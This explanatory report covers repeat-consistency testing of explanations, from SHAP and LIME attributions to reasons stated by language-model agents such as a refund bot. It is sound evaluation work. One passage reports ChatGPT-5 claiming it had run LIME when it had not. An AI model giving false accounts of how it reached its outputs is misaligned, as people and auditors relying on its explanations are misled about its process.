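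### Sorting reasons into classes

A shop's refund policy has a limited number of grounds for refusal, so the tester can list them in advance and assign each reason to a class. Two reasons count as the same if they belong to the same class. The list needs a written codebook that defines each class and gives examples.

The classes should describe claims, not topics. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), two language models scored a text for political risk and cited the same feature, but only one treated it as a risk. A class called "condition of the item" would hide that kind of disagreement. The codebook also needs a class for empty reasons. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which sorted people's and models' reasons for calling an image real or synthetic, had a class for responses that reported no visible signs of AI but gave no concrete observation. For the refund agent, "decided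 under our refund policy" would go in that class.

Once the reasons have classes, the tester can calculate a pairwise agreement score. If *n* runs give reasons in several classes, with *n*ₖ runs in class *k*, the score is:

*C* = Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose five runs of the agent all refuse the refund and give reasons A, A, A, B and B. The score is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4, which means that 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs agree. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) use this score in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* for five runs of models that translate requirements into logical formulas. They note that it is the same as a term in Fleiss' kappa, an established statistic for agreement between several raters.

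The score is lower than the share of runs that give the most common reason, which is 60% here. An agent that gives one reason in 19 of 20 runs scores 0.90, although the share is 0.95. A requirement should therefore state which figure it uses.

To find out how well a language model sorts reasons, testers usually compare its labels with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

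*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each put 90% of reasons in the "late" class, they would agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

A good codebook clearly improves agreement. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) classified how chatbots respond to pushy users. Six language models agreed with the author's labels at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 when they used a codebook, but only 0.68 to 0.81 when they used an earlier set of rules. Agreement also depends on the sample. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a language model's agreement with two people was 0.91 and 0.80 over 200 survey responses, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the 100 that were picked at random, though with wide margins of error.

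Some classes are harder to apply than others. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) sorted the reasons that people and models gave for preferring one literary text to another. Three language models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70 on whether a reason mentioned formal constraints, but only 0.47 on whether it mentioned novelty. People reached only 0.27 on novelty. For the refund agent's reasons, "late" should be easy to apply, while "customer acted in bad faith" would probably be hard.

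### Deciding whether a difference is large

A distance of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with, so Hwang and colleagues use two kinds of random baseline. For Euclidean distance, they use a Dirichlet model, which randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features, with a few features getting most of it on average. The baseline is the typical distance between two of these random lists. For rankings, they use a Mallows model, which generates random variations on one ranking. Variations that put more pairs of features in a different order are less likely. The baseline is the average distance between two variations.

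Hwang and colleagues try several settings of each model and use the lowest baseline as the threshold. For four features, their settings give thresholds of about 0.083 for Euclidean distance and 0.23 for top-3 Jaccard distance. In the loan example, the Euclidean distance of 0.0045 is far below its threshold, but the Jaccard distance of 0.5 is well above its own. When they reran SHAP on real data, the Euclidean distance also almost never exceeded its baseline, while the top-3 Jaccard distance often did.

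These baselines are rough guides. Hwang and colleagues chose the settings to match the variation they saw in SHAP, and they warn that exceeding a baseline doesn't prove that a difference is statistically significant or harmful in practice. The fixed total of 0.4 is also a problem for cases with much smaller totals. If a case has four positive attributions that add up to only 0.05, the distance cannot reach 0.083, even if all the weight moves from one feature to another.

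When reasons are given in words, the baseline can come from other cases. Wullschleger and colleagues shuffle the texts to compare each with one about a different item, then use the average similarity as the chance level in the kappa formula. Suppose the agent's reasons for the same refusal have an average similarity of 0.80. If its reasons for unrelated refusals average 0.75, kappa is only 0.2, but if they average 0.30, it is 0.71. An agent that always gives the same stock sentence scores 1 on both averages, which leaves kappa undefined and lets the tester detect the repetition. The correction can also lower the score of an agent that gives accurate reasons. If nearly all refused returns really are late, accurate reasons for unrelated refusals will be similar, which raises the chance level. The tester should therefore report both averages.

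Human variation is another possible baseline. For a repeat test, the better measure would be how much one clerk's reason changes when the clerk is asked about the same refusal twice. Ten clerks may well give different reasons for one refusal, so variation between people is the wrong comparison. It is also a lenient standard, since several explanations from one language model were closer in meaning to each other than explanations that different people wrote for the same label (*EVADE*, 2025).

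Fixed cut-offs are simpler, but the right cut-off depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (Siebers and Frantz, 2026) treats a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 as close equivalence and one below 0.6 as dispersion, though not necessarily disagreement. In the study, four language models answered the same questions about a research paper. Their answers had an average similarity of 0.67 for "what" questions but only 0.47 for "why" questions. Reasons for a refusal answer a "why" question, so a cut-off taken from factual questions would count too many of them as different.

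The most useful standard for whether two explanations are the same is whether the reader would respond to them differently. A customer who hears that the item shows signs of use can send photographs, while one who hears that the return window has closed can check the delivery date, so the difference matters regardless of the cosine similarity between the two reasons. By this standard, the two SHAP runs differ if the bank tells the applicant only the leading feature, but hardly at all if it says that four factors counted about equally. The answer can depend on the reader. "One day late" and "forty days late" may be the same reason to an auditor, but a customer is much more likely to appeal against the first.

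### Two explanations that are both true

Suppose the shop refuses any return that is late or shows signs of use, and one customer's return is both. Each fact is a sufficient reason, because it would lead to a refusal by itself. Neither is necessary, because without it the other would still lead to a refusal. If the agent cites lateness in three runs and signs of use in two, every reason it gives is true of the case, but the agent scores only 0.4.

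Each reason is true but incomplete, and the missing part can mislead, so a test can reasonably penalise it. The customer may wrongly conclude that an earlier return would have brought a refund. The refused loan applicant could lose more. If either her debts or her short time at the address would have been enough for the bank to refuse her, and it mentions only the debts, she may pay them off and be refused again.

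Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, describe a method that can detect this situation by changing parts of the input and calculating how often a given change reverses the decision. For the refund, changing only the date or only the item's condition would never reverse the refusal, but changing both always would. Asking a language model directly whether its reasons are sufficient or necessary is less reliable, since *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) found that models had systematic difficulty judging this.

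The test should count the two reasons as inconsistent, because the customer's explanation still depends on which run they got. The tester should also record that both reasons were true, because the agent then needs to state every sufficient reason, or follow a fixed rule about which to state first, rather than stop giving a false one. If the agent states several reasons, the tester can compare whole sets. Wullschleger and colleagues match the items in two sets as well as possible, add up the similarities of the matched pairs, double the total and divide by the number of items in both sets. If one run gives "late" and "used" and another gives only "late", the score is 2 × 1 / 3, or 0.67, because the second explanation is incomplete but not unrelated.

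Two feature attributions can also differ and both be true. SHAP measures a feature's share by replacing other features with values from a background group of people, and Hwang and colleagues point out that changing the group changes the quantity being measured. An applicant's income might count against her compared with all past applicants, but in her favour compared with other refused applicants. If two runs instead use different random samples of the same group, they estimate the same quantity, and any difference between them is estimation error.

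## Repeating the test on feature attributions

The size of that estimation error depends on how SHAP and LIME calculate their attributions. Both run the model many times on altered versions of one case, and both usually choose some of the alterations at random.

### How SHAP computes an attribution

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. It treats the features as the players, and the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output as the winnings. SHAP works out each feature's share by comparing outputs with and without that feature. A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes values from other people's records, called background rows, and averages the results.

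Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant for a large loan who has a good payment history but low savings. The table adds invented numbers for the model's average estimates of the probability that she would repay.

| Features taken from the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Payment history | 0.72 |
| Savings | 0.48 |
| Loan size | 0.54 |
| Payment history and savings | 0.66 |
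| Payment history and loan size | 0.66 |
| Savings and loan size | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.36 |

If *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in the set *S* come from the applicant, and *d* is the number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The weights average the feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. For savings, the calculation is:

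⅓(0.48 − 0.60) + ⅙(0.66 − 0.72) + ⅙(0.24 − 0.54) + ⅓(0.36 − 0.66) = −0.20

Loan size gets −0.17 and payment history +0.13. With −0.20 for savings, the three values add up to −0.24, the gap between 0.36 and 0.60. Low savings are the main reason for the refusal because their value is the most negative.

SHAP's attributions can change between runs because the background rows are sampled at random. A bank may have tens of thousands of past applicants, but SHAP often uses a sample of about 100. Suppose a second sample gives an average of 0.54 when only savings are taken from the applicant and 0.48 when only loan size is, and leaves the other rows of the table unchanged. The attributions are then −0.17 for savings and −0.20 for loan size. The main reason has changed, although the model and its output for this applicant have not.

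The choice of feature combinations can also introduce randomness. The number of combinations grows from 8 for three features to 65,536 for 16, so Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, evaluates a random selection and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. *shapr*, a software package for Shapley values, reduces the resulting variation by evaluating each combination together with the set of features it leaves out (*shapr*, 2025). When the budget is large enough to cover every combination, Kernel SHAP evaluates them all, which removes this source of randomness (*RelShap*, 2026).

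### How LIME computes an attribution

LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs them all through the model, and fits a simpler model to the outputs, usually a linear one. Its coefficients are the explanation. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, write the fitting step as a choice of the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ *π*(*z*)(*g*(*z*) − *f*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

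Here *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for the altered copy *z*, and Ω is an optional penalty for complexity. The weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original case grows, so *g* mainly has to match the model near this applicant.

Repeated calls to LIME can give different results because it draws new copies at every call, according to *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies another source of variation for tables of data. When the standard software sorts a number such as income into bands, it picks a random value within the band for each copy.

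*S-LIME* (2021) reports repeated LIME runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with a random forest of 500 trees as the model. The runs selected different features and ranked even the top three in different orders. Using more samples (perturbed copies of the input) helps, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares rankings from fewer samples with the same method's ranking at 1,024 samples, for ten text inputs. In one of two comparisons, LIME's rank correlation was 0.62 with 128 samples and 0.79 with 512. Kernel SHAP did slightly better, at 0.67 and 0.84.

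The number of features also matters. Telnoff and colleagues applied LIME to scanned invoices, budgets and forms, blacking out regions of the page instead of changing numbers. The average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 with one standard method of dividing up the page and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid, which gives LIME only 16 regions to rank. However, regions drawn around blocks of text were more accurate than the grid. When the researchers uncovered a blacked-out page region by region, starting with the most important, the model's confidence rose faster with the text-block regions (a score of 0.76, against 0.59 for the grid).

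Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on 120 people from US census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. Some of SHAP's advantage may come from extra computation, since each SHAP explanation used about 60,000 altered cases (1,500 combinations with 40 background rows each), while each LIME explanation used 5,000.

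### How often SHAP changes its reasons

Hwang and colleagues measured how often chance changes the reasons a person would receive from SHAP. They used two random seeds, a model seed that controls training and an explainer seed that controls the choice of background rows. When only the explainer seed changes, SHAP explains the same decision by the same model each time.

They used four datasets to train five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (another method that combines many trees), a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They explained each test case five times with 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's tutorials, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

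The share of pairs whose Euclidean distance exceeded the random baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The top-3 lists were far less stable. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting serious late payment, 10% to 65% of pairs exceeded the baseline, depending on the model and which of three methods was used to sample the background rows.

A pair of top-3 lists exceeds the baseline if even one feature is replaced, so the percentages include pairs in which the third and fourth features only swapped places. Checking whether the top feature changes is a stricter test, and its results differ greatly between datasets. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background rows.

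| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with different top-3 features | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, 67.7% of people had more than one leading feature across their five runs, compared with 8.1% on German Credit. A bank therefore can't rely on a published figure and has to run the test on its own model and customers.

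In three of the datasets, the budget of up to 1,024 combinations covers every combination, so the background rows should be the only source of chance. German Credit has too many features for that, so its reruns are affected by both the background rows and the choice of combinations. Hwang and colleagues found that the setting meant to hold Kernel SHAP's choice of combinations constant had no effect on that dataset.

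### One refused applicant

FT-Transformer gave one applicant in German Credit a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the amount of credit, the applicant's existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, all three were different: savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The first list might lead the applicant to ask for a smaller loan, and the second to build up savings.

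| Feature | Range of attributions in five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Amount of credit | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

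This is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues estimate that their random model of rankings has only a 0.002 probability of producing this much disagreement. For the median applicant in the same dataset, the probability is 0.68, and three features make the top 3 in at least four of the five runs.

The explanation was unstable even though the model was 94% confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident ones were less stable for several types of model. This may be because a confident prediction can have many small attributions of nearly equal size, which a slight change can reorder.

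### Other methods and retrained models

The applicant's two lists came from the same method and the same model, so the difference between them is a failure of repeat consistency. Disagreement between SHAP and another method, or between two models that a bank has trained on the same data, is a different problem.

Explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into this problem. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They also compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. On a neural network that predicts reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. They had run the sampling methods until the results settled, or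 with far more samples than usual, so chance explains little of the disagreement. They then showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Credit models show the same pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but Kendall's tau for the order was only 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the model's 17 features would share about six, so an overlap of eight is only modestly better than chance.

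Much of this disagreement is legitimate, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. A LIME coefficient describes how steeply the model's output changes with a feature near the applicant, while a Shapley value is the feature's share of the gap between the output for the applicant and the average output for a background group. A bank should choose which quantity to report and then test whether its method measures that quantity consistently.

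Retraining can also change attributions, because it changes the model itself. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 neural networks that differed only in chance elements of training, and compared attributions wherever two similarly accurate networks made the same prediction. The top features often differed. On tables of data, the random starting weights generally caused more disagreement than the order of the training examples or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Hwang and colleagues, who varied the model seed, found that retraining generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. When retraining changes an explanation, both versions may be accurate, so stabilising SHAP would not help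 a customer whose stated reason changes after an update.

A tester can separate these effects only by first measuring how much attributions vary between reruns. Patel did this in a study of what happens when an organisation such as a bank records ages in bands instead of years. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it varied between reruns in all six set-ups, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the reruns, a tester could easily have blamed the age bands for LIME's changes in the other four.

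### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* recommends for LIME as one of two options. The applicant above would then always receive the same list, but only because the bank kept using the same arbitrarily chosen seed. An auditor who repeated the run with that seed would find nothing wrong, so a test of the method has to vary the seed. Recording the seed is still worthwhile because it lets the bank reproduce the explanation a customer received.

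The other option is to remove the random sampling. *OptiLIME* (2020) discusses a version of LIME that uses existing training records instead of random copies. That version is stable, but it may describe the model badly where there are few training records, which could be the case for the bank's most unusual applicants.

TreeSHAP can use the structure of decision trees, and of models built from them, to calculate Shapley values exactly. This removes the error from sampling combinations of features, but the result still depends on how the method fills in absent features. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP with Kernel SHAP on credit data. TreeSHAP gave negative attributions to several middle and higher age groups, while Kernel SHAP's attributions were much closer to neutral. Pratama and Tseng's model combined four tree-based models with neural networks, so they had to use a sampling version of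 SHAP to explain all of it. An exact explanation of just one of the tree models would not have described the combined model that made the decision.

Larger backgrounds reduce the error. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of random background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-3 features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records cut the share to 0% after rounding. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks even with all 790 training records, because SHAP was also sampling combinations of features.

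Computing time is a weak reason for a bank to avoid using more background rows when it has to explain a single refusal. Hwang and colleagues report that computing attributions for 9,000 people with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per person.

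Choosing the rows more carefully helps less reliably. Compress Then Explain, which picks rows to represent the whole training set, lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit, the share rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.9%.

K-Means gives much more stable results. It sorts the training records into clusters and uses the 100 cluster centres as background rows, which vary little between runs. But the explanations can still differ from those based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 features differed in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, against 6% with random rows. Hwang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily an error, because a compressed background may define a different comparison. An explanation using K-Means may correctly show how an applicant compares with 100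 summary customers, and the bank would mislead her only if it presented this as a comparison with all its past customers.

Averaging several runs also reduces random error, but when SHAP computes every combination of features, averaging works no better than using a larger background. SHAP already averages over the background rows, so the mean of five explanations with 100 rows each is the same as one explanation with all 500. Averaging across methods is harder to justify. Pratama and Tseng rescaled SHAP and LIME scores and took the mean, which produces a single ranking even where the two methods rank features differently. Apicella and colleagues suggest that attributions from several good models may be averaged, and that the average should be reported with its standard deviation or with how often each feature ranked at the top. This suits a bank that also combines those models' predictions,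 but if only one of the models made the decision, the average doesn't describe that model.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution, as in the table for the refused applicant. As an illustration, they suggest calling a feature stable if it reaches the top 3 in at least four of five runs. None of this applicant's features meets that threshold. Telling the applicant this would be more honest than picking one of the lists, but it would not give them a reason for the refusal. The bank should therefore first increase the number of rows and combinations to see whether an order emerges. If several features remain nearly equal, it can report them together. A narrow range would not show that the attributions are right, since the ranges reflect only what varied between the runs. With K-Means the ranges would be narrow, but the values may be answers to a different question.

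## Repeating the test on the reasons language models give

SHAP and LIME explain a decision that the model has already made. A language model usually writes its decision and its reason in one text, so both can change when a tester runs the case again. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the case. The tester saves everything the agent received, such as the customer's message, the order record and the date.
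2. Collect repeated answers. The tester runs the case, say, 20 times, each in a new conversation so that the agent can't copy its earlier reasons.
3. Group the answers by decision.
4. Compare the reasons within each group, for example by sorting them into classes and calculating the pairwise agreement score.

Suppose the refund agent refuses a refund in 17 of 20 runs and grants it in 3. In the refusals, it cites the closed return window 11 times, signs of use 5 times and "our refund policy" once. The agreement score for the decisions is (17 × 16 + 3 × 2) / (20 × 19) = 0.73. The score for the reasons it gives for refusing is (11 × 10 + 5 × 4) / (17 × 16) = 0.48. Three grants are too few to calculate a useful score for the reasons it gives for granting the refund.

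The two scores should stay separate because they indicate different faults. A combined score, which counts two runs as matching only when both the decision and the reason match, would be 0.36 here if the three grants share a reason. An agent that refuses every time but keeps changing its reason could get the same score, though the shop would have a different problem to fix. Workday, a business-software company, gives the same advice in *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, its account of research it sponsored.

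### Asking in the same run or afterwards

A tester can ask for the reason in the same run as the decision, or afterwards by adding a question to the finished conversation. Asking afterwards can't affect the decision, and it lets the tester ask about the same conversation 20 times. But the model then explains a decision it reads in the conversation, much as it would read someone else's, and the reason it gives may have played no part in the original run. If customers receive the decision and the reason in one message, the tester should collect them that way too.

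Asking a model for a reason in the same run as its decision can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that most conversational models made more rational choices between risky options when the prompt also asked for a one-sentence explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. A shop that adds a "reason" field to a working agent should therefore retest the agent's decisions.

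Teofili and colleagues studied entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They had three models judge pairs of records and score how much each field, such as title or price, had counted. For 20 pairs, they then asked each model how it had calculated the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the same rule of thumb every time, while Llama-3.1-8B described many different procedures. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a formal explanation method, though several of its answers described the numbers as only illustrative. Teofili and colleagues concluded that none of the models had run a formal explanation method, so ChatGPT-5's most common answer was false.

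### Reruns with nothing changed

Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability (agreement when someone takes the same test again) from parallel-forms reliability (agreement between versions of a test that should be equivalent). *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies both ideas to the choices of language models. Repeating a prompt exactly measures test-retest reliability, while rewording it or adding an irrelevant detail measures parallel-forms reliability.

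In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of instructions, such as a limit of 200 words. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero, giving a justification and then a yes or no. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts on a question agreed, but the justifications often differed. The table shows the share of runs in the largest group of matching justifications.

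| What the models checked | 5 runs | 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 33% | 19% |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 42% | 35% |
| The review avoids corporate jargon | 69% | 76% |
| The review gives at least two project examples | 94% | 96% |
| The review includes a specific phrase about growth | 99% | 99% |

In the word-count check, a model might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. Both are under the limit, so the verdict stays the same but the evidence for it changes. The justifications nearly always matched when the evidence was a specific item in the text, such as a project. Some of the low scores for tone may be too harsh, because the software that grouped the justifications used a strict threshold and could have counted two wordings of the same reason as different reasons.

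Part of the fall from 33% to 19% comes from the measure. The largest group in five runs can't be smaller than 20%, whereas in 90 runs it can be as small as about 1%. The pairwise agreement score doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of runs.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each answer included reasoning and a list of three to five key factors. Across reruns, the average cosine similarity of the reasoning was 0.66 to 0.89, depending on the model, but the Jaccard overlap of the key factors was only 0.03 to 0.13.

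Bolla and colleagues compared all pairs of runs, including those with different answers, but the different answers can't explain much of the gap. MedGemma, a medical model, gave the same answer in 96% of runs, but its key factors overlapped by only 0.07. Differences in wording may explain more. The researchers describe no step for matching synonyms, so "fever" and "high temperature" may have counted as two factors.

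Most of the models in these two experiments were small or are now well out of date. The experiments on stronger models also changed something between runs.

### Changing the prompt

Teofili and colleagues also compared each model's explanations under three prompts. One prompt only described the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added ten solved examples with explanations. At temperature zero, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of fields averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B.

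These prompts differ in content as well as wording. The solved examples show the model which fields other explanations treated as important, so some change is reasonable. Teofili and colleagues also do not describe excluding cases in which the prompt changed the decision. They ran every experiment five times and found that the average scores hardly varied, but an average over many record pairs can stay steady while individual explanations change.

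The models' explanations also conflicted across levels of detail. The researchers had each model score individual words instead of whole fields, then averaged the word scores within each field. The resulting ranking of fields often barely correlated with the ranking the same model gave when it scored the fields directly.

### Changing irrelevant details

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, tested explanations of shopping recommendations. They invented 200 products and 100 shoppers, and asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to explain why a shop had recommended a particular item. They then altered the shopper's history and asked about the same item again. For 20 of the shoppers, they made five kinds of change, each at five levels of severity:

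- adding random items
- shuffling the order of events
- adding items from categories the shopper rarely visits
- replacing items with others from different categories
- deleting details such as ratings and dates

The prompt always named the recommended item, so the decision could not change, and the models were explaining a recommendation they hadn't made.

Zhang and colleagues scored each pair of explanations from 0 to 1 with a weighted average of their similarity in words, keywords, phrasing and length. The overall average was 0.51. The largest model scored 0.53 and the two smallest scored 0.49. Explanations were most alike in length (0.71) and least alike in phrasing (0.38). The severity of the change hardly mattered, as the average was 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe.

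Workday concludes that the models reacted to the presence of a change, not to its size. A simpler possibility is that the changes had almost no effect, and the score of about 0.53 mostly reflects how much the wording varies anyway. That would also explain why the scores were nearly equal at every level of severity. Zhang and colleagues report no reruns with the history unchanged, so their results don't show whether two explanations of the same history would also score about 0.53.

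A good explanation should reflect some of the changes. At the highest severity, for example, the researchers replaced up to half of a shopper's history with items from other categories. In another example, they added sports items to the history of a shopper who mostly bought beauty products, and the explanation for a skincare product then mentioned an "active lifestyle". Whether that is a fault depends on whether the shopper had taken up sport or had lent someone the account.

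### Changing only the description of a tool

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, kept the situation the same and changed only what the text implied about it. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they had to describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 to 7. They could also use a second tool, which was described as clearing "accumulated state" and restoring a neutral baseline but had no effect on the task.

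After a model used this tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the runs succeeded. In a comparison group, the second tool was a plain status check, and ratings fell by only 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. With the soothing description and a neutral message, ratings fell by 1.29 points. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and report only on task progress, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

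These were reports about the model's own condition, not reasons for a decision. The result could mean that the model wrote whatever suited the description, or that the description changed its internal state, as a placebo can change a patient's pain, and the model reported that state accurately. Szeider points out that the ratings are a poor guide to task progress in either case. The models' accounts of their state in words changed less than their ratings did, and not by a statistically significant amount.

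A shop could adapt the test by giving its refund agent a tool that is described in its instructions as a fraud check but always returns "check complete". If the agent then starts citing suspected fraud, the reason comes from the tool's description, not from anything in the case.

### Comparing cases with the same label

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of different cases that had the same label. It used SHAP to explain how three small language models classified film reviews as positive or negative, so the explanations were scores for words, not reasons the models stated. On one set of reviews, explanations with the same label had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 for BERT, 0.20 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DistilBERT.

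Sakib and colleagues treat low similarity as a sign of unstable reasoning, but two reviewers can like a film for different reasons and will rarely use the same words. Like Honegger's clusters, the test therefore penalises a model for having more than one good reason for a label.

The researchers also replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which lowered BERT's score from 0.110 to 0.095. But they compared the reworded reviews with each other rather than with the originals, so the drop doesn't show how much rewording changed the explanation of any one review.

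### When an explanation should change

The reason a model gives should change when a fact that supports it changes, but not when an irrelevant detail changes. To check this, a tester needs three versions of the case: the original, one with a relevant change and one with an irrelevant change. The tester also has to run each one several times, because the model's reasons vary even when the case stays the same.

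The effect of a change can then be written as:

*E* = (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/2 − *B*

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the pairwise agreement scores within the original and the changed version, and *B* is the share of matching pairs when one run comes from each version. On average, *E* equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' class shares, so it averages zero if the change makes no difference. In this invented example, the original return is late and shows signs of use, and the agent refuses it in all 20 runs of every version.

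| Version | Cites lateness | Cites signs of use | Agreement within version | Agreement with original | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 0.56 | | |
| Different customer name | 13 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Return now on time | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Changing the customer's name had no detectable effect on the agent's reasons. The reasons for the original customer agreed with those for the renamed customer only 56% of the time, but they agreed with each other no more often. Moving the return date had a large effect, as it should. If the name had affected the reasons, the fault could have been in the decision process rather than the explanation, as with the model that used postcodes.

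*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) shows how much a model's outputs can vary even when the prompt stays the same. At temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct with an unchanged prompt, and 57% were distinct when the researchers altered the input. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Someone who saw only the higher figures would attribute all the variation to the altered inputs, although some of it occurs without them. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every output was distinct, so a tester would have to compare meanings, rather than count distinct texts, to detect any effect of altering the input.

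### How random variation undermines other tests

To check whether a self-explanation is true, many tests delete the factor the model cites and see whether its decision changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests don't suit language models, partly because identical inputs can produce different outputs. Suppose the refund agent refuses a request in 90% of runs, and deleting a sentence from the request doesn't change that rate. A tester who compares one run before the deletion with one run after it will still see different decisions 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and will then wrongly conclude that the sentence mattered.

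The medical study probably has this problem. Bolla and colleagues removed each cited factor from the question, asked the model again, and counted the factor as a cause if the answer changed. They found fewer causes on questions that the model answered consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). Chance alone would produce some of that correlation, because an unsteady answer may change no matter which factor the researchers remove.

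Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so deleting a fact from the prompt may change the output for reasons unrelated to that fact.

The argument is strong against tests that rely on single runs, but a tester can run the case 20 times before the deletion and 20 times after it, then compare the refusal rates. As a control, the tester can delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

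### Training for consistent explanations

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed explanation-consistency finetuning, which trains a language model further on examples whose explanations agree across related questions. If the refund agent tells one customer that the shop never takes back opened items, it should not accept another customer's opened item. This training targets related cases, so a model could improve on them and still give different reasons when the same question is repeated exactly.

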